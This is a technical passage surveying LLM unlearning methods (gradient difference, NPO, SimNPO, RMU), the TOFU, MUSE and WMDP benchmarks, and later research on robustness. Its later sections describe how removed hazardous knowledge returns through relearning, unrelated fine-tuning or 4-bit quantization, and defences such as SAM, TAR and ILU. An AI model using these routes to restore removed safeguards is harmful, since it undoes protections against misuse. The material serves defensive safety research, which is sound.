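$$L(\theta) = \log\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x_f) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_r)$$

Here $f$ marks an example from the forget set and $r$ one from the retain set. Maini and colleagues found that this objective works better than gradient ascent alone. But the forget term still has no lower bound, so lowering it far enough can offset any increase in the retain loss. If the average loss per token on the retain set rises from 0.5 to 3, the typical probability of a correct token falls from 0.61 to 0.05. Making each forget token 12 times less likely offsets that increase completely. With a larger $\lambda$, forget tokens must become even less likely to offset the same increase, but the possible damage is still unlimited.

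Maini and colleagues also tried penalising the KL divergence between the original model and the model being trained on the retain set, with the original model's distribution as the first argument. After two passes through the forget set, Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's career plans with a few plausible words and then "running running running". None of their four methods reached a forget quality above 0.01 on the two-author task with this model, and on the larger tasks, models that forgot well were unusable.

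The damage was greater for material more similar to what was being removed. Using gradient difference to remove ten invented authors made answers about the remaining ones much worse and answers about real authors somewhat worse, while answers about general facts stayed about the same. The ascent term seems to cause much of the damage, since *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) largely preserved utility on TOFU by replacing that term with a different loss.

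Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This is ordinary SFT, so the loss is bounded below. Zhang and colleagues found that such models also began to claim ignorance on common-sense questions. The retrained model wouldn't behave like that, and would more likely give a fluent wrong answer.

### NPO: DPO with only the rejected answer

Zhang and colleagues got a better forget loss from the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$, which compares the implicit rewards of a preferred and a rejected answer. In unlearning there is a rejected answer, the forget text, and no preferred one. Dropping $\hat r_w$ and rescaling gives negative preference optimisation (NPO):

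$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{p}{q}\Big) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{p}{q}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives the forget text and $q$ is the reference model's. As $p$ falls to zero, so does the loss, and it can't go lower. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+q^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta\log p$$

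which is the gradient of gradient ascent times a weight. Training starts at $p = q$, where the weight is 1 and the two methods take the same step. After that the weight shrinks, at a speed that depends on $\beta$:

| $p/q$ | Weight at $\beta = 1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.18 |

With a large $\beta$, training nearly stops once the text is a hundred times less likely than it was before unlearning. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

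A setting of 1 may be less safe than it looks, because $p$ and $q$ refer to the whole text. In an answer of 50 tokens, a ratio of 0.01 means that each token has lost only about 9% of its probability, which may leave the answer easy to recover. A ratio of $10^{-10}$ means that each has lost 37%. Lee and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used 0.9, and both credited the NPO paper. At $p/q = 0.01$, the weight is 25 times smaller with the higher value, so two sets of results labelled "NPO" may come from quite different methods.

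Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 under NPO therefore moves the model about as far as going from 10 to 100. The proof is for logistic regression with nearly independent examples and plain gradient descent. The TOFU experiments used AdamW, which cancels much of the effect of a gradient's size, but the retain gradient still makes up more of each step when the forget gradient shrinks.

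In those experiments, on Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO variants were the only methods to pass the 0.05 threshold on the ten-author task. On the 20-author task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass while keeping most of the model's utility. Some older methods also passed on the two-author task, a result Maini and colleagues had never seen. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues evaluated after every step on this task and reported each method at its best point.

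Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, although they had also expected a retain loss to help utility at the expense of forgetting. Only larger values hurt forget quality. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like those of the retrained model. With $\lambda$ tuned to 5 and 12, they made a model forget 50% and 90% of TOFU respectively, with a forget quality above 0.05 and a utility above 0.55.

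NPO's restraint has a cost. A gradient analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly.

### SimNPO and explicit constraints

NPO measures success by how far the model has moved from the reference model, and Fan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong yardstick. Some of the forget text was strongly memorised and some hardly at all. NPO starts both with a weight of 1, and it goes on pushing down text that was unlikely to begin with. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which still includes the method among those it tests, gives the loss as

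$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin. Take $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. A memorised answer with a typical token probability of 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.95, and a barely known one at 0.1 starts with 0.18. More of the training therefore goes to the text that needs it. On the ten-author task in TOFU, Fan and colleagues got closer to the retrained model with SimNPO than with NPO, especially on strongly memorised answers.

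Choosing $\lambda$ is awkward under any of these losses, because it trades units of one loss for units of another. A constrained formulation replaces it with a limit that a developer can state directly:

$$\min_\theta L_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_r(\theta)\le L_r(\theta_0)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable damage. A common method is to raise $\lambda$ while the retain loss is over the limit and lower it otherwise, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target.

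A bi-level formulation nests one optimisation problem inside the other. One version minimises the retain loss over the weights that minimise the forget loss. This gives priority to forgetting, whereas the constraint above gives priority to retention. The forget loss in this version must be bounded below, which rules out gradient ascent. Both formulations protect only what the retain set covers.

### RMU: scrambling the activations

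A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has a different problem. The aim is to lose a whole field, and the forget set is only a sample of it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which ignores the model's output and acts on its activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in the frozen original, the losses, averaged over tokens, are

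$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2, \qquad L_r = \mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ is a random unit vector, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Training pulls the activations on dangerous text towards this meaningless target and keeps those on harmless text close to their original values. Both losses are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero, and the gradient shrinks as the activations approach the target.

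Li and colleagues compute the loss at one layer and train only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. The later layers don't change, but they receive input they can't use. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

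They also found that RMU works less well at middle and later layers. Their Adaptive RMU, which makes the target's length proportional to that of the original activation, worked at most layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) instead uses the original activation plus random noise as the target. RMU needs a fair amount of tuning, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the trained layers and $c$ separately.

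### WMDP and its 2024 results

The benchmark that Li and colleagues published with RMU has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about related knowledge that someone building a weapon would also need. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A successful method brings accuracy close to 25% without lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

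For biology, the forget set consisted of papers related to the questions, and for cybersecurity it consisted of documents from GitHub. The model never trained on the questions. These results are now history, on models from late 2023:

| | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| with LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
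| with SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| with SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| with RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| with RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| with RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

RMU removed between 82% and 89% of the models' above-chance accuracy in biology and lowered their MMLU scores by 1 to 2 points. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other losses, ruined the model's ability to converse but barely reduced its knowledge of biology.

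The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets, fell heavily. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because training on related material tended to restore the knowledge that had just been removed. They suggest giving vetted researchers access to the original model.

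A low WMDP score also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since a model could retain it and still answer badly. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B give the answer. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model and failed after 2,500 on the unlearned one, but they tried only one question from each field. They concede that RMU, which changes just three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

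### MUSE and privacy

Lee and colleagues built the MUSE benchmark around what each party to a deletion request would want. The person making the request wants the model to stop reproducing the text, stop answering questions about it and show no sign of having been trained on it. The developer wants to keep the model's other abilities and to handle requests that are large or come one after another. The forget sets are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The news set alone has 0.8 million tokens, compared with 0.15 million in TOFU.

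The privacy test uses the fact that models tend to have a lower loss on text they were trained on. An attacker tries to separate the forget set from similar unseen text by loss. The AUC score summarises the result: 0.5 means that loss doesn't separate the two, a score near 0 that the forget set has the lower loss, and a score near 1 that it has the higher. MUSE compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

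$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5 and the unlearned one 0.1, the result is −0.8, and the data still look like training data. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.9, the result is 0.8. In that case unlearning has raised the loss on the text so high that it stands out again, which reveals that the record someone wanted erased was in the training data. Objectives that keep raising the loss after the text is forgotten are especially prone to this.

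Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced both copying and knowledge of the content to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the best at removing the content, but it sharply reduced the model's general usefulness and often showed privacy leakage. It also performed poorly on large forget sets and successive requests. Jang and colleagues had found that forgetting in small groups is easier, but they were dividing up one fixed set of short passages, whereas in MUSE each new request adds to the total. Lee and colleagues concluded that existing methods weren't ready for real use.

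### How the tests and results have held up

| | To be forgotten | Success means | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Same truth ratios as the retrained model, high utility | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | Six criteria, from copying to repeated requests | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Accuracy near 25%, other scores unchanged | No |

A method can meet one of these goals and fail another. RMU's nonsense answers are acceptable on WMDP, but on TOFU they would immediately distinguish the model from a retrained one.

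*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) argues more broadly that many of these benchmarks share properties that can make a method look like an advance when it isn't. TOFU is open to this criticism because its facts enter the model through a short round of fine-tuning just before the test, and the researchers know exactly which examples contain them. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that, in real cases, even finding the right forget and retain sets is hard. Yet at the end of 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still called TOFU the de facto testbed for the field.

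*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the easiest TOFU task, which is to forget two authors, leaving little room for improvement. Its method trains a helper model to remember the forget set and forget the rest, then subtracts the helper's logits from the main model's. On the larger tasks, its answers overlapped with the true ones about as much as the retrained model's did. The older methods scored far lower, mostly because their answers were nonsense.

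*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) objects that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes to the weights. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features of an activation alike, even though dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap within it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), RMU mostly changes activations along their main directions, where further training can easily reverse the changes. TOFU, MUSE and WMDP score a model right after unlearning, so their standard scores wouldn't reveal such a reversal.

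## 2024 to 2026: unlearning that came undone, and optimisers chosen to make it last

Until 2024, researchers who wanted better unlearning mostly changed the forget loss and kept Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept the existing losses and changed the optimiser to Sophia, which uses the curvature of the loss. The resulting models forgot more, usually without further harm to their other abilities. Later researchers found that the forgetting often didn't last, and by late 2025 they were proposing cruder optimisers than Adam as a remedy.

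### SOUL: steps scaled by curvature

SOUL starts from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if some examples had not been in its training data. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If the forget set contributes $g_f$, the other examples must contribute $-g_f$, so once the forget set is gone, the trained weights $\theta_0$ no longer minimise the loss. Newton's method estimates where the new minimum is by dividing the gradient by the curvature:

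$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta_0 + H^{-1}g_f$$

The matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. The formula is gradient ascent on the forget set, with longer steps where the loss is flat and shorter ones where it curves strongly.

If a model has a single weight $\theta$ and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ on each of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, training ends at their mean, 3. At that point the gradient for the 6 is −3 and the total curvature of the three examples is 3, so the formula for forgetting the 6 gives 3 − 1 = 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 would give 1.5. The step is too short because $H$ still includes the curvature of the forgotten example. Two more steps with the same $H$, using the gradient of the remaining examples, bring the weight to 1.67 and then 1.56.

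For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so any practical version needs strong approximations. When Jia and colleagues tried a single influence step on TOFU, the test with invented authors, accuracy on the authors to be forgotten fell only from 85.3% to 84.3%. They therefore took many small steps with Sophia, which keeps just one curvature estimate $h$ per weight:

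$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(\gamma h,\,\varepsilon)},\,1\right)$$

Here $m$ is a running average of gradients, as in Adam, and the clip keeps each entry between −1 and 1. For gradient ascent on the forget set, the minus sign becomes a plus. Suppose two weights both have $m = 0.001$, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. At the setting $\gamma = 0.04$ that the researchers used, the first ratio is 0.025 and the second is 2.5, which the clip reduces to 1, so the weight in the flatter direction moves 40 times as far. With steady gradients of equal size, Adam would move both weights equally.

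Sophia estimates $h$ from squared gradients, which Adam also averages in $v$. Adam divides by the square root of that average, while Sophia divides by a multiple of its estimate and then clips the result. The two are therefore more similar than the labels "first-order" and "second-order" suggest. They also take about the same time on TOFU, 30 to 32 minutes with AdamW and 30 to 35 with Sophia.

These are the results for forgetting 20 authors with Llama-2-7B-chat, as percentages of correct answers:

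| Loss and optimiser | Forgotten authors | Remaining invented authors | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Gradient difference, AdamW | 72.8 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Gradient difference, Sophia | 10.3 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| Training to decline, AdamW | 37.0 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| Training to decline, Sophia | 28.8 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.0 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| NPO, Sophia | 16.0 | 81.3 | 89.0 |

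Sophia greatly improved unlearning with gradient difference and modestly improved it with the other two losses. On another task, it reduced the overlap between a model's continuations and the Harry Potter books. For making Llama-2-7B less toxic, Sophia helped when the model was trained to decline but had almost no effect with gradient difference.

The TOFU result for gradient difference also looks better than it is. When asked about a forgotten author, the model produced a string of brackets, which a model never trained on that author wouldn't do. Jia and colleagues gave it a perfect forget quality of 1.00, but they had redefined that score to reward a difference between forgotten and remaining authors instead of similarity to a retrained model. They also counted a fall in AUC from 0.79 to 0.22 on a privacy test as an improvement. By the reasoning behind MUSE, 0.22 is almost as bad as 0.79,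 because an attacker could reverse the test and get 0.78.

They ran one robustness check. Prompts designed to bring back the forgotten answers raised accuracy after NPO from 16% to 25% with AdamW, and to 20% with Sophia. The check did not change the model's weights, and they acknowledged that it was not comprehensive.

### How forgotten material returns

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and then repeat the original questions. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used NPO to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions dropped from about 64% to 26%, close to guessing. After relearning on a few dozen examples, accuracy returned to 63%.

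A model can relearn removed material without training on the forget set, so a customer who fine-tunes it for an unrelated purpose could restore that material by accident. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on six ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, sorting news articles and judging the tone of film reviews. RMU had cut accuracy on the biology questions to 32%, but accuracy averaged 58% during this fine-tuning. On MUSE's news articles, a score for word-for-word copying fell from 58.4 to 2.5 after NPO, then rose to 57.3 after fine-tuning on commonsense puzzles.

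Compression can also undo unlearning, without any training. To save memory, users often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.07. Four bits allow 16 values, spaced 0.01 apart, so a weight of 0.0312 becomes 0.03. If unlearning had moved that weight to 0.0322, it would still become 0.03, and the change would be lost. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.0006 apart, so the change would survive.

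Unlearning tends to make changes of this size. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a hundred steps of Adam move a weight by about 0.001 at most. If the quantized values are 0.01 apart, about nine in ten weights moved that far still round to the same value as before. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports a matching pattern on Llama-2-7B, where most methods did much worse at 4 bits but only slightly worse at 8. Only gradient ascent seemed to survive 4-bit storage, but it had badly damaged the model's usefulness.

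Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, report an especially clear case of compression reversing unlearning. NPO with Adam cut the copying score on MUSE's news articles from 58.4 to 0.9. After 4-bit compression, the unlearning no longer had any effect on this score, which rose to 34.0, compared with 34.2 for a compressed model that had never gone through unlearning.

### Preparing for the worst nearby weights

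One reply is to train the model so that small changes to its weights can't restore the forget text. Fan and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that undoes the most forgetting. The outer minimisation makes the forget loss low even there. Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, but if the loss is roughly linear near $\theta$, the worst change points along the gradient:

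$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta)\rVert}$$

This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models perform well on new data. Each step needs two gradients. For a gradient of (3, 4) and $\rho = 0.01$, the trainer first moves the weights by (0.006, 0.008), which raises the forget loss by about 0.05. The trainer then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. To a first approximation, the method minimises

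$$L_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta)\rVert$$

so it favours weights where the forget loss is flat in every direction.

The radius of 0.01 is very small for a model with 7 billion weights, where a single Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can have a length of about 0.8, or 80 times the radius. Relearning therefore almost immediately leaves the region that the min-max problem covers. If SAM works, the flatness must extend far beyond the radius used in training. The radius can't easily be increased, since Fan and colleagues found that 0.1 interfered with unlearning, while 0.001 gave little protection.

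They also tried other ways to flatten the loss. Randomised smoothing averages the forget loss over random nearby weights instead of taking the worst ones, and weight averaging combines the weights from several points in training. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where lower is better, for three increasing numbers of relearning examples, all below 100.

| | Before relearning (%) | Fewest examples (%) | Middle amount (%) | Most examples (%) | MMLU before relearning (%) |
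|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 44 |
| with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 42 |
| with randomised smoothing | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 41 |
| with weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 46 |

SAM did best, but mainly by slowing recovery. With the most examples, the model unlearned with plain NPO regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost, and the model unlearned with NPO and SAM regained about three quarters. Comparing the MMLU scores with Zephyr-7B's 58% before unlearning also shows how much general knowledge was lost with this version of NPO.

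SAM improved RMU and gradient difference too, though RMU with SAM stayed weaker than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because RMU trains only three layers, while an attacker can retrain all of them. Prompts designed to bypass unlearning greatly reduced the effect of plain NPO but did not reduce that of NPO with SAM. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since applied SAM to models that handle images as well as text.

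### Practising against simulated attacks

SAM allows for one small step by an attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had already simulated longer attacks. Their concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The method, TAR, starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning and then minimises

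$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In each round, the trainer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for several steps as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard still works. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to prepare it for later training. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through every step of the attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. If an attack moves a weight from 0 to 0.3 and the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at 0.3 is 2, the trainer uses that 2 to update the original weight at 0. The retain term combines the ordinary next-token loss with a penalty for changing the activations on harmless text.

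Tamirisa and colleagues found that an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over many tokens, eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step. Entropy also has an upper limit, so this objective can't grow forever, as the one in gradient ascent can. They also tried the more obvious choice, the attacker's cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, but the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell back to a low level.

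"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests models trained with TAR against up to 26 kinds of attack, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and reports resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. It includes some of these attacks because they had broken earlier versions of TAR. A safeguard that has passed only one relearning test may fail when an attacker changes the settings.

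### Leaving later fine-tuning nothing to gain

Wang and colleagues wanted protection against ordinary fine-tuning without having to simulate it. They borrowed from invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for a model that is optimal in several environments at once. Each fine-tuning dataset $D$ counts as an environment. Their method, ILU, multiplies the model's output by a number $w$, normally 1, and penalises any gain from changing that number:

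$$L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta) + \kappa\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}L_D(w\circ\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

If raising $w$ by 1% would lower the loss on $D$ by 0.002, the derivative is −0.2 and the penalty is $0.04\kappa$. When the penalty is zero, slightly rescaling the output no longer lowers the loss on $D$. Real fine-tuning can change billions of weights instead of one number, so the formula doesn't guarantee protection, and the case for using it rests on experiments.

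In the experiments, a single dataset of school mathematics problems was enough. It also protected against fine-tuning on the other five tasks, and adding two more datasets to the penalty didn't help. Using the forget set itself as $D$ worked less well, because the penalty then conflicts with the forget loss. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, again as accuracy on the biology questions:

| | After unlearning (%) | Average during unrelated fine-tuning (%) | After relearning on forget examples (%) |
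|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64 | 63 | not tested |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | not tested | 40 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 44 | not tested | 46 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 | 50 |

ILU nearly eliminated the damage from unrelated fine-tuning, and the models learned the new tasks about as well as before. SAM was better when the attacker had forget examples. NPO starts at 48% here but at 26% in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, who accepted a lower MMLU score (44%, compared with 57% here).

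Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the direction the weights moved. With NPO, later fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes from unlearning. The cosine between the two changes was −0.41, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. With ILU, the cosine was 0.09, so the two changes were almost at right angles.

They also compared ILU with TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. During unrelated fine-tuning, accuracy on the biology questions averaged 39% after plain NPO, 30% after NPO with ILU and 30% after TAR. Training took 15 minutes for NPO, about two hours for ILU and more than five days for TAR. The comparison somewhat favours ILU, because TAR is designed to resist deliberate attacks and unrelated fine-tuning is a milder test.

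### Optimiser grade

SAM, TAR and ILU all change what the trainer minimises. Lang and colleagues changed only the optimiser, as SOUL had, but they measured how long the forgetting lasted. They ranked optimisers by "grade", meaning how much information about the loss each one uses:

| Grade | Information used | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Second order | Gradients and curvature | Sophia |
| First order | Gradients | Adam, SGD |
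| First order, compressed | Gradients rounded to a few bits | 8-bit Adam, 1-bit Adam, signSGD |
| Zeroth order | Only the value of the loss | AdaZO |

8-bit Adam rounds Adam's update to 256 possible values. 1-bit Adam keeps only the sign, so each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\text{sign}(m)$$

and every weight moves by exactly the learning rate, even when its gradient has just flipped from 1 to −1 and Adam would take only a twentieth of a full step. SignSGD does the same with the sign of the current gradient.

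Before compression, NPO worked about equally well on MUSE with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and 1-bit Adam. After 4-bit compression, higher-grade optimisers generally held up worse. Sophia did worst, followed by Adam, while 8-bit and 1-bit Adam did better. These results don't contradict SOUL, which measured how much a model forgot and tested prompts but not changes to the weights. They do mean that the optimiser that makes a model forget most may not make the forgetting last.

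Lang and colleagues attribute the benefit of compressed gradients to rounding, which they say removes noise by making slightly different values the same. But 1-bit Adam rounds the updates, and the weights can still take arbitrary values. A simpler possibility is that full-length steps move more weights far enough for the change to survive 4-bit rounding. This fits an earlier finding that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more robust to compression. Measuring how far each optimiser moved the weights would help decide between the two explanations.

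### Estimating a slope without a gradient

Zeroth-order methods never compute a gradient. They change all the weights slightly in a random direction, measure the loss, do the same in the opposite direction, and compare:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(\theta+\mu u_i)-L(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, $\mu$ is the size of the probe and $q$ is the number of directions.

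The function $f(x) = |x|$ has a true slope of 1 at $x = 0.05$. With a probe of 0.1, the two measurements are $f(0.15) = 0.15$ and $f(-0.05) = 0.05$, so the estimated slope is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.2 = 0.5. At $x = 0.2$, both measurements fall on the same side of the corner, so the estimate equals the true slope of 1.

The 0.5 is also the exact slope of a different function, the average of $|x|$ over the interval from $x - 0.1$ to $x + 0.1$. Averaging rounds off the sharp corner at zero. Likewise, with many weights, the estimate on average equals the gradient of the loss averaged over nearby weights, apart from a scale factor. A very narrow dip in the forget loss hardly affects that average, so the method tends towards wide regions of low loss. Randomised smoothing has the same goal but uses ordinary gradients, while SAM minimises the worst loss among nearby points instead of the average.

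Zeroth-order updates are noisy because a random direction in 7 billion dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. Lang and colleagues reduced the noise by drawing the directions from a sphere and using AdaZO, an adaptive zeroth-order optimiser. Even so, before any compression or relearning, models forgot less with zeroth-order training than with Adam. But after 4-bit compression or 100 steps of relearning, less of the forgotten material was usually recoverable with zeroth-order training than with any other optimiser in the comparison.

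### The mode-connectivity test

Lang and colleagues suspected that zeroth-order training leads to a different region of the loss. To check, they mixed the weights of two unlearned models,

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

and measured forgetting and retention as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. If the scores stay steady all the way, the models have linear mode connectivity, which suggests that they lie in the same basin. Models trained with Adam, signSGD and 1-bit Adam passed this test with each other's weights whenever Adam was one of the pair. Zeroth-order training and Adam did not.

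This is reasonable evidence that the two solutions differ, but weaker evidence that the difference causes the robustness. The copying score on the Harry Potter books was 20.7 for the zeroth-order model and 0 for the Adam model, so it had to change somewhere on the line between them. Unlearning with 1-bit Adam also survived compression better than unlearning with Adam, even though both ended in the same basin, so a separate basin can't be the only way to make unlearning more robust.

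### The hybrid and its results

Lang and colleagues propose a hybrid that alternates 20 steps of Adam, which unlearns efficiently, with 20 zeroth-order steps, always ending with zeroth-order steps. For MUSE's news articles, they used blocks of 50 steps. On the books, blocks of 5, 20 or 100 steps gave similar robustness. Halving the zeroth-order share of each round made the forgetting less durable, while halving Adam's share slightly reduced the forgetting itself.

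The table shows results for NPO. The copying scores are before and after 4-bit compression, and the last two columns are before compression.

| Optimiser or method | Copying, books | Copying, news | Retain-set knowledge, books | HellaSwag, books (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 58.4 → 34.2 | 66.9 | 50.0 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0.9 → 34.0 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0 → 30.7 | 0.7 → 14.4 | 35.9 | 33.2 |
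| Randomised smoothing | 0 → 34.5 | 5.0 → 29.5 | 54.6 | 31.1 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 19.5 | 35.2 | 29.7 |
| Zeroth order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 21.3 → 17.3 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 8.9 → 8.4 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On the books, only the hybrid produced complete forgetting both before and after compression, and it kept as much retain-set knowledge as Adam. It also resisted relearning better than Adam or SAM, and took 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Adam and 36 for SAM. On news, its forgetting was stable but less complete to begin with.

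The results in the last column are worse. The hybrid scored 28.4% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its score fell from 37.3% to 23.5%. The model had kept its retain-set knowledge but lost most of the commonsense and science ability that these tests measure. NPO with Adam did nearly as much damage, so the problem isn't unique to the hybrid. The hybrid's perfect forgetting is therefore a weaker result than it appears from the copying score alone.

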